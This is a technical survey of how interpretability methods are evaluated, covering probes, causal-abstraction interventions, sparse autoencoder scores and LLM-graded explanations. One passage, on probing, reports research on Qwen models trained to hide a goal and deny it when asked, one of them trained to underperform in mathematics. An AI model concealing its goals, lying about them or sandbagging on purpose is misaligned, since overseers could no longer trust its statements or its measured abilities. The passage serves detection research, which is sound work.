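A linear probe can also do worse than a non-linear one because of how researchers fit it. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), MLP probes beat the best linear probe at recognising correct answers to trivia questions in all three small models tested, for instance by 0.759 to 0.711 on Gemma-2-2b. The paper notes that such gaps can arise when a linear method estimates the spread of the activations badly. The MLP probes are better detectors whatever the cause, but their lead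 supports a claim about non-linear representation only if a better-fitted linear probe also fails to match them.

### Is a failed detector missing something?

Trying stronger probes is one way to check a negative result. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) did this after linear probes on the image model DINOv3 proved much less accurate for the most intense cases in the paper's data. An MLP and a small transformer showed the same decline, so the limits of a linear probe were not the cause.

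Another way to help a weak probe is to change what the network computes before the probe reads it. In *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), adding an instruction to classify the prompt improved the detection of malicious inputs on new data in 22 of 27 comparisons, by up to about four points of AUROC. In Gemma, the signal pointed in different directions for different data sources until the added instruction aligned them. Llama and Qwen already had a shared direction and gained little. This method resembles the relabelling in Othello, except that it changes the activations instead of the labels.

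Hollinsworth and colleagues also append a question, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", before they read the activations. They tried this on eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Seven came from an earlier study by Cooney and colleagues, which had found probes ineffective. The new probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 or more on five of the eight, so the earlier probes failed largely because they missed structure that was there. But finding it probably didn't require a high-capacity probe, because the model's output probabilities for admitting or denying the lie worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the most powerful probe.

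The probe scored only 0.63 on one of the eight models, which was trained to underperform in mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that this model doesn't believe it has the goal when asked without any lead-up. The score rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. The probe may therefore have been correct that the model didn't hold the belief at that moment, but a miss could produce the same score.

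## Do interventions on the model remove the problem?

A probe's accuracy shows what information someone can read from an activation, but researchers usually also want to know how the network uses that information. An intervention tests this more directly. The researcher changes the activation, lets the network finish its computation and checks whether the output changes. But in practice, a trained probe or alignment map determines which part of the activation to change, and its capacity can affect the result much as a probe's capacity affects its accuracy.

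### Decodable but useless

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) probed for a property that the network could not be using. They trained sentence encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. They then trained MLP probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences. For one LSTM encoder, the probe scored 82.8% when the encoder had been trained on the past-tense data and 82.9% when it had been trained on the same number of ordinary pairs (guessing gives 50%). The probes' training and test sentences had no target verbs in common, so the probes had not simply memorised words.

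Much of the information about tense came from the encoders' pretrained word vectors. When the same kind of encoder was trained on the full dataset from random word vectors, the probe scored 61.4% instead of 82.5%. In artificial tasks, networks even encoded properties that the researchers had added to the data as random noise. A control task would not expose any of this, because the activation really does contain the information that the probe extracts.

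### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, delete a property from a network's activations to test whether the network uses it. They train a linear probe for the property, remove from the activations the directions the probe relies on, and train a new probe on what remains. They repeat this until a probe does barely better than always choosing the most common label, then run the rest of the network on the reduced activations. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

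They applied this to BERT's activations just before it predicts a word. With nothing removed, BERT predicted the word correctly about 94% of the time, because the word was visible in the input.

| Property | Linear probe's accuracy | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy after removal | BERT's accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
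| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detect phrase boundaries easily, yet BERT predicts words just as well after information about those boundaries is removed. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy is almost unrelated to how much removing the property worsens BERT's word predictions.

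The result for dependency labels is much weaker than it looks, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing that many at random does nearly as much harm. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word behind a mask, as in BERT's own training, the procedure removed every dimension, and targeted and random removal both left an accuracy of 4.7%. The evidence is better for fine-grained part of speech, where random removal does far less harm, and where restoring the true tags and retraining the prediction step brought accuracy back to 92.7%.

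The procedure removes only what a linear probe can find. In the Othello network, for example, linear probes could hardly distinguish black discs from white ones, so the procedure would leave most of the information about colour. A probe with a hidden layer could still read it, and so could the network's later layers, which aren't linear. If the procedure has no effect on the network's behaviour, the network may not use the property, or the procedure may not have removed it.

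### Swapping part of an activation

Causal abstraction tests the more detailed claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two-digit addition.

1. Write down the algorithm and name its variables. Here they are the sum of the ones digits, the sum of the tens digits, and a carry, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9.
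2. Choose a layer and an alignment map, which picks out the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry.
3. Take two inputs, a base (27 + 64) and a source (18 + 11). The carry is 1 in the base and 0 in the source.
4. Work out what the algorithm would answer for the base if it had the source's carry. The answer is 81 instead of 91.
5. Run the network on both inputs, copy the carry part of the source's activation into the base's activation, and let the network finish.

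If the network now answers 81, the swap counts as a success. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

The simplest alignment map assigns each variable its own set of neurons. But networks often spread a variable over many neurons, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) notes, so Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation *R* of the activation. DAS rotates both activations, copies the first *k* coordinates from source to base, and rotates back:

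*h*_new = *R*⁻¹(first *k* coordinates of *R h*_source, remaining coordinates of *R h*_base)

Suppose an activation has two neurons, and the variable is stored in their sum. The base activation is (1, 3), with a sum of 4 and a difference of −2. The source activation is (5, 1), with a sum of 6. Rotating by 45 degrees makes the sum and the difference separate coordinates (apart from a scale factor), so DAS can copy only the sum. The result, (2, 4), has the source's sum and the base's difference, and copying individual neurons can't produce it.

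During training, the network's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts *R* to make the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's answers as often as possible. So the map is trained on correct answers, just as a probe is. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) gives the usual reading of the score, that a high IIA means the network faithfully implements the hypothesis. That reading assumes that the map only locates the variable and computes nothing itself.

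### A map that can match any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any map that one can reverse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the map, any network matches any algorithm, given five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as there are for text.
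- No layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a place.
- The network solves the task.

Pimentel and colleagues used the second assumption to argue that every layer holds the same information. Tiago Pimentel also co-wrote this paper.

The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. Because there are only countably many activations, the map can turn each one into a list of numbers in which each number alone identifies the whole input. If the first number is meant to be the carry, then after a swap it might identify 18 + 11 while the others identify 27 + 64. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so the map can send it back to any unused activation. That can be one that makes the network output 81, perhaps one very close to the activation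 for 40 + 41, in which case the map has done the calculation and the network only outputs the result.

Unlike the theorem, the experiments also cover networks that can't do the task. In one task, a small network received four vectors and had to decide whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were. Sutter and colleagues compared rotations with nonlinear maps made from reversible neural networks. For an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately, rotations gave much lower IIA at the third layer than at earlier ones, which would suggest that the variables are harder to find there. With a nonlinear map, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer. The most complex map also reached over 80% IIA on networks with random weights.

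The researchers then tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order both times. Nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. They also matched it, though less accurately, to small trained models that never learn the task.

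For the 410-million-parameter model, the result depended on the map's complexity:

- An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at about step 3,000.
- A four-layer map did almost as well but dipped around step 1,000.
- Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training.
- The linear map roughly followed the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end.

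The linear map therefore seems the best guide to what the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so it too may have learned some of the task.

### Restricting the map

An obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks whose algorithm they knew. Let *A*, *B* and *C* be three equalities between input vectors. The formulas (*A* and *B*) or (*B* and *C*), and *B* and (*A* or *C*), always give the same answer but have different intermediate variables. The researchers trained one network to store the variables of the first formula and another to store those of the second. At the layer where they had placed the variables, linear maps gave a perfect score to the formula each network was trained on. The other formula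 scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With nonlinear maps, both formulas scored almost equally well in both networks.

This is good evidence for simple maps, but the test favours them because training had forced each network to keep the variables in separate neurons. An ordinary network may not separate its variables this way. When they wrote *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks do. But most searches have used linear maps, which would miss such a variable.

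The two formulas also illustrate a problem separate from the map's complexity. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with several parts of it. So a perfect IIA for one algorithm doesn't rule out another. Using a larger family of maps can add matching algorithms but can't remove any, since every algorithm that matches under a small family also matches under a larger family that contains it. Anyone who claims that a network implements an algorithm therefore needs to name the family of maps, just as a person making a claim about usable information names a family of predictors.

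Some non-uniqueness is harmless, because different coordinates can describe the same mechanism. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) identifies which changes of representation are guaranteed to preserve a known abstraction.

### New inputs and random networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from examples. One algorithm for the task with four vectors stores the first vector and does everything else at the end. A nonlinear map fitted to this algorithm on 1,000 training examples reached an IIA above 99% on those same examples. With 1.28 million training examples, its IIA never exceeded 55%, barely better than guessing. The map apparently lacked the capacity for such a large lookup table.

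Sutter and colleagues therefore suggest testing maps on inputs that differ from the training data. In their main experiment with names, the training and test sentences were different but shared names. When they used separate sets of names, even the nonlinear map failed on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. The earlier perfect match with the random model had thus depended on names from the training data, much as a probe's success on a control task depends on words from its training data.

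Testing on new inputs doesn't always reveal that the map is solving the task itself, though. In the task with four vectors, the test vectors were new random numbers, so a lookup table would have failed, but the most complex map still scored over 80% on random networks. Random layers keep the vectors distinguishable, so the map could probably learn to compare them by itself, just as a probe with a hidden layer can compute XOR.

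A comparison with a random network does show when the map, rather than the model, is responsible for successful swaps. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a study of language models that responds directly to the dilemma, uses a similar idea within one model. It keeps the map linear, measures how often swaps succeed with a random subspace or through simple leakage of the answer, and counts only the learned subspace's margin over those baselines. It also tests whether a subspace learned on one type of case works on another. Such transfer would be surprising if the map had merely fitted its training data.

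### Activations the network would not normally produce

A swap may create an activation unlike any that the network produces by itself. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described how this can mislead. This can happen when one direction in the activation separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, while another affects the output but stays inactive on ordinary inputs. A swap along a direction between the two uses the first to activate the second, so the network appears to use a variable that it ignores. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that involving directions the network ignores doesn't necessarily make an intervention wrong.

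One could respond by accepting only swaps that stay among the activations the network normally produces. *Parasite Features* shows that this restriction may not be enough, and that even linear maps can give false credit.

Suppose a network stores the gender of a sentence's subject in a coordinate *g* (−1 for masculine, 1 for feminine) and its grammatical number in *n*. The network ignores *g* when choosing the verb, which is singular if *n* is negative and plural if *n* is positive. "The man" gives (*g*, *n*) = (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1). We can test the absurd algorithm that feminine subjects take plural verbs by using a linear map with coordinates *p* = *g* and *q* = *n* − 1.5*g*. For "the man", *q* is 0.5. Copying *p* = 1 from "the woman" while keeping *q* at 0.5 gives *n* = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so the network chooses a plural verb, as the algorithm predicts. Yet *n* = 2 could be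 a normal value for a plural subject.

A rotation that swaps one coordinate can't do this here, because it can change *n* by at most half the difference in *g*, and that only moves *n* from −1 to 0. The linear map succeeds because it can also stretch. If the two genders were further apart, a rotation would be enough too.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature, and they found one for this algorithm in Pythia-1B. Their maps were rotations followed by a free linear transformation of only two coordinates. These maps controlled the verb much better than plain rotations did.

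A carry is a plausible variable for a model to use in addition, unlike gender in choosing a verb's number. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, yet rotations fail to find a carry in it, while the slightly stronger maps succeed. To check whether the model uses what these maps found, the researchers deleted the two dimensions involved. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting two random dimensions. The model may have compensated for the loss, so this test isn't conclusive. But the researchers could also train maps that used the same carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no normal method of addition would need.

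They also moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded the output at each. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the carry, however, the direction that separated the prompts was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. Llama may still store a carry in some nonlinear form, which both kinds of map would have missed.

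## What does a reconstruction score for a sparse autoencoder show?

Sparse autoencoders generate candidate features, whereas probes and alignment maps test a property or an algorithm that a researcher has already thought of. The autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers then try to work out what each direction stands for. The method relies on the superposition hypothesis, that a network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions because each feature has its own direction and only a few are active at a time.

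Researchers have no list of true features to check the dictionary against, so they mostly judge an autoencoder by how well it reconstructs the activation. The grader is the autoencoder's own decoder, which is trained together with the encoder that supplies its input.

### How the autoencoder works

Let *x* be an activation with *d* numbers, and let the dictionary have *n* entries. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard design as

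*z* = ReLU(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*_pre) + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_pre

The first line is the encoder. For each dictionary entry it computes a weighted sum of the activation and sets negative results to zero, which gives a list *z* of *n* strengths. The second line is the decoder. Each column of *W*_dec is one direction, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths. Training minimises

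‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and ‖*z*‖₁ is the sum of the strengths. A larger *λ* pushes more strengths to zero. Gao and colleagues dropped this penalty and used a rule called TopK, which keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so that the researcher chooses the number of active entries directly.

An autoencoder can score higher without finding better features if it has more entries, more of them active at once, or an encoder that is better at choosing among them. A larger dictionary lets the same number of active entries carry more information. Specifying which 32 entries are active takes about 426 bits with 131,072 entries and about 650 bits with 16.8 million, not counting their strengths. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it unfair to compare reconstruction errors across dictionary sizes. An infinitely large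 dictionary could hold a direction for every possible activation and rebuild each one perfectly with one active entry, but it would be a lookup table and reveal no structure.

### Two reconstruction scores

The normalised error is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation. The fraction of variance explained is 1 minus that:

FVE = 1 − E‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / E‖*x* − E[*x*]‖²

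An FVE of 0 is no better than predicting the mean, and 1 is perfect. (The same formula can score an activation rebuilt from a text.)

FVE gives more weight to whatever varies most, whether or not the network uses it. Suppose an activation has one coordinate with a variance of 99, which later layers ignore, and another with a variance of 1, which determines the output. An autoencoder that reconstructs only the first has an FVE of 0.99, although it has lost the coordinate that determines the output.

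Loss recovered measures the effect on the network instead. Researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction, let the language model finish, and record its average log loss on the next token, usually with natural logarithms. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, define the score as

loss recovered = (*H*\* − *H*₀) / (*H*_orig − *H*₀)

where *H*\* is the loss with the reconstruction, *H*_orig the model's normal loss and *H*₀ its loss when the activation is set to zero.

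Suppose, for example, that the normal loss is 3.0 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits), the loss with the activation set to zero is 12.0, and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.3. The share recovered is 8.7 / 9.0, or 96.7%. The score is this high only because zeroing the activation does so much damage. If zeroing had raised the loss to just 6.0, the same reconstruction would have scored 90%. In both cases the reconstruction adds 0.3 nats to the loss, which is a lot for a language model. It raises the model's uncertainty from the equivalent of choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens to choosing among about 27.

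Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder had 16 million entries and recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. Gao and colleagues recommend reporting this equivalent compute because it is easier to interpret.

### What larger dictionaries add

Reconstruction improves predictably with size. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the normalised error as

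exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *n* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

The second term doesn't contain *n*, so it is an error that no dictionary size removes. The formula gives these approximate values.

| Dictionary entries | FVE with 32 active | FVE with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 16.8 million | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Unlimited | 0.80 | 0.82 |

With 32 active entries, making the dictionary 128 times larger adds 12 points to the FVE. Allowing four times as many active entries in the smaller dictionary adds 8. An FVE is therefore hard to interpret without the dictionary size and the number of active entries.

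The rate at which reconstruction improves with dictionary size also differs between layers. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) found that the shape of a layer's activations predicts this rate. In their experiments on 150 artificial surfaces, the rate depended on the surface's number of dimensions, and the error that remained with the largest dictionary depended on its curvature. A dictionary of straight directions can only approximate a curved surface, so a lower FVE in one layer may reflect that layer's geometry rather than a worse autoencoder.

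Reconstruction may also improve without any new features when the activations for a feature have a curved structure. If they lie on a circle, as those for the days of the week do, an autoencoder can cover the circle with more and more directions, each active on a shorter arc. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) worked out when this reduces error more than finding new features does. Suppose the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+*α*), and using *m* entries for a curved feature reduces its error to *m*^−*β*. If *β* is smaller than *α*, the autoencoder reduces error more by continuing to refine common features than by finding rare ones, and the number of features found per entry falls towards zero as the dictionary grows. In one simulation with a single curved feature, a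 dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real autoencoders behave this way, because nobody has measured *α* or *β* for real features. When their artificial features also varied in strength, extra entries soon stopped helping, and the problem disappeared.

There is better evidence on whether larger dictionaries are more useful. Gao and colleagues found that most of their other measures improved with size, including how well a single entry could predict known properties such as sentiment. But Karvonen and colleagues got mixed results when they tested over 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight measures. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 entries, loss recovered generally rose, as did the scores a language model gave to descriptions of the entries. Two measures of how cleanly entries isolate concepts got worse for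 most designs.

One of these measures is feature absorption. An entry for "starts with S" may fire on 95% of the words that start with S and miss a seemingly arbitrary 5%, because more specific entries have taken over those words. Training encourages this. Suppose one entry represents pigs and another represents mammals. The autoencoder can build "mammal" into the pig direction and leave the mammal entry off whenever a pig comes up. This uses one fewer active entry and reconstructs the input just as well, but the mammal entry no longer fires on all mammals.

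The other measure starts with a probe that is meant to predict profession but has learned to rely on gender. Researchers delete a few dictionary entries related to gender and check whether the probe then predicts profession more accurately. For most designs, larger dictionaries did worse on this test, even when researchers deleted more entries to allow for the larger size.

The exception was the Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features at the same time. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, it reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading designs but performed best on five of the eight measures at the usual numbers of active entries. Someone choosing an autoencoder by reconstruction alone would have rejected it. Its advantage on the gender test didn't appear in a much smaller model, Pythia-160M.

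### Dictionaries whose true features are known

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four sparse autoencoder designs on these activations, each with numbers of total and active dictionary entries that matched the data.

When all features were equally common, three designs reached an FVE of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the true directions. One of them, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs reached an FVE of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%. Autoencoders with the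 same reconstruction score can therefore differ about fivefold in how many true features they recover.

This is partly because some features occur far more often than others. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. An autoencoder could miss every feature in the rarest half and hardly lower its FVE.

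The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike real ones. But TopK succeeded, so the task was possible, at least when the features were equally common. The other three designs failed, and their FVE did not indicate it.

### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues used real activations to compare normally trained autoencoders with versions whose training was restricted. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, so only the encoder learns. A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so random projections determine what each entry responds to. A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each of its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

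The table gives results for a BatchTopK autoencoder with 73,728 entries, about 160 of them active, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In the probing test, a classifier must recognise a concept, such as a text's topic, from the single most relevant entry. The editing test involves changing one fact about a subject without changing others, for instance making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

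| Autoencoder | FVE | Probing, one entry | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random directions | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen decoder, random directions matched to the data | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders on standard measures, but the comparison they highlight uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. On FVE, the gap between trained directions and truly random ones is large. Trained autoencoders beat the frozen versions by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons of FVE across layers and models, but in only 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used three training runs, so the lack of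 a significant difference is weak evidence that the versions are equal.

Only the soft-frozen decoder comes close on FVE, and it is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of being within reach of any starting direction, but their calculation counts only exact matches, and a direction can become much more like a feature without matching it. When they raised the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95, FVE fell from 0.79 to 0.69, as one would expect if the soft-frozen decoder had been learning within the limit.

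The frozen decoder with uniformly random directions, none of them learned, illustrates capacity more clearly. On average, 160 random directions picked without looking at the activation could capture at most 160/2,304, or about 7%, of it. The frozen decoder explains 43% of the variance, so most of that must come from the encoder's choice among 73,728 directions and from any regularities in the activations that make the choice easier.

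The editing scores also need care because an edit that does nothing can score about 0.5. The score averages two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving the others alone, and such an edit fails the first but passes the second. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen decoder had an FVE of 0 and probing at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained version. The two scores are close because almost everything on this test scores about the same as doing nothing. In layer 12 of Gemma, the trained autoencoder does clearly better than doing nothing.

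Scores from probing with one dictionary entry also have a narrow range. Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 in the same layer of Gemma without an autoencoder, by probing with single numbers from the activation. The test also uses labelled examples to pick the most relevant entry, and a large dictionary gives more chances of a coincidental match.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model and trained the autoencoder normally. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and dictionaries with 64 entries for every number in the activation and 32 entries active at a time. They compared each trained model with the same model before training, a version with all its weights replaced by random ones of the same scale, and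 a version that kept the trained word vectors but randomised the other weights. As a further control, they replaced the word vector at every token in the trained model with new random noise, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

For the main score, a language model read a description of an entry and judged whether marked words in a passage activate it. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in the small models. On reconstruction measures such as fraction of variance explained (FVE), trained and random networks were also much closer to each other than either was to the noise control.

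A random network still keeps words distinguishable, which is also why probes do well on untrained networks. In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, one entry in layer 12 fires on the word "trainers" and another, in layer 4, on "papers". These entries are easy to describe, and the descriptions may well be correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned the concepts. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that the autoencoder may faithfully represent the simple computation a random network performs.

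They found that trained and random networks differ in how widely each entry's activity is spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained networks, while entries in random networks mostly kept responding to one or a few tokens. Only trained networks had entries that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well. Random networks therefore match the trained networks' average score with simple features, and the average doesn't reveal the more abstract features in trained networks.

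Loss recovered can't help with this comparison. A random network predicts text so badly that replacing its activations makes little difference.

### Do the features help with a task?

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether dictionary features make better probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had run on the front page. For each task they found the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and an MLP, applied to the activations of Gemma-2-9B.

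They chose the best method for each task on validation data, so that test results couldn't influence the choice, and compared test scores with and without autoencoder probes among the candidates. With plenty of data, autoencoder probes were chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them as candidates slightly lowered the average test score. They also brought no improvement when examples were few or classes were unbalanced. When labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data, plain logistic regression did at least as well overall. One autoencoder entry detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it didn't fire on the French translation at all.

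The autoencoder probe's win rate depended heavily on the baseline. When all the probes read only the last token, it beat the ordinary ones on 2.2% of tasks. When it could use each entry's highest strength over the whole text while the ordinary probes still read one token, it won on 19.6%. Kantamneni and colleagues then added an attention probe that also read the whole text to the ordinary probes, and the win rate fell to 8.7%. They suspect that a weak baseline explains part of an earlier positive result from Anthropic.

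They also found that dictionary size mattered little for these probes, but increasing the number of active entries helped. So the better reconstruction from a larger dictionary did not improve classification.

This is evidence against using autoencoders for classification, but weaker evidence that their features are meaningless. The data-processing inequality implies that the strengths contain no information that the activation lacks. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even the model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage.

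In one case a single dictionary entry did better than the ordinary probe, a logistic regression. The entry's predictions often differed from the labels in a standard dataset that classifies sentences as grammatical or not. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority answer differed from the dataset's label for about a quarter of them. On held-out sentences that the dataset had mislabelled, the entry was considerably more accurate than the logistic regression, which was trained on the original labels. But the logistic regression also revealed many of the bad labels, so finding the problem didn't require an autoencoder.

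### What a reconstruction score can rule out

None of these critics argues that autoencoders learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods, and Heap and colleagues say that trained networks may contain much that the averages in their study miss. People who use autoencoders can add that the purpose is to find features nobody has thought to label, which a test with 113 labelled tasks doesn't measure. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a few studies in which this seems to have worked, including one that found undesirable features in a model trained to predict human preferences. But each study looks at a single example, and their baselines vary in quality.

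FVE can exclude some explanations if there is a suitable floor to compare it with. In layer 12 of Gemma, random directions matched to the data reach 0.57, so an autoencoder with an FVE of 0.55 would give no evidence that its directions reflected any learning. The trained autoencoder's 0.85 covers about two-thirds of the distance from that floor to a perfect score. A good encoder with random directions can't explain this result, but many different sets of learned directions could. Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds among the known failures of autoencoders, and a good FVE doesn't show which of two different dictionaries is right.

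A poor reconstruction is more conclusive than a good one. Karvonen and colleagues call good reconstruction at a given sparsity "necessary but not sufficient", and its necessity matters to anyone trying to explain a model's behaviour completely through its dictionary features. If replacing GPT-4's activations with their reconstructions lowers its performance as much as removing 90% of its pretraining compute, the features leave out much of what GPT-4 uses, and even a perfect explanation of all 16 million features would not cover it.

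## How much of an explanation's score comes from the language model that grades it?

A sparse autoencoder produces unlabeled directions, so researchers use language models to describe what each direction responds to and to grade the descriptions.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In OpenAI's 2023 method, an explainer reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short description of the neuron. A simulator uses that description to predict the activations in test passages. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations over all tokens. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a simulator that predicts 0, 1 and 2 where the real values are 0, 5 and 10 gets a perfect score of 1. The test passages usually include both random passages and those where the neuron fires most strongly.

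*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) argues that an explanation should instead work as a classifier. An autoencoder feature is inactive on almost all text, so whether it fires matters more than how strongly. The paper proposes two tests that need less compute. In detection, a judge reads the explanation and several passages, and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether they fit the explanation. For a feature about American football positions, the judge should accept a passage with "tight end" marked and reject one with "about" and "men" marked. The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on active and inactive passages, so a judge that always gives the same answer gets 0.5.

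The same explanation can score well on one test and badly on another. In Paulo and colleagues' work, the explainer described one feature as firing on verbs that link a subject to additional information. This explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the judge recognised marked verbs such as "is", but only 0.43 on detection, because many passages contain such a verb. An explanation about web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the simulator had to predict which part of each address the feature fires on.

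To compare the tests with human judgment, Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 explanations described 700 passages. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing may have had an advantage because the top rating was for explanations that describe the activation of the tokens, which is close to what a fuzzing judge decides.

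### Stronger explainers and stronger scorers

OpenAI found that average scores rise with the explainer's capabilities, though GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. A year later, Paulo and colleagues found that explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those by Llama 3.1 70B, and that both were similar to human ones. Explainers may have reached the limit of what can be said about these features in a sentence. But the scorer could also cause such a plateau, because a better explanation won't score higher if the scorer can't use its finer distinctions.

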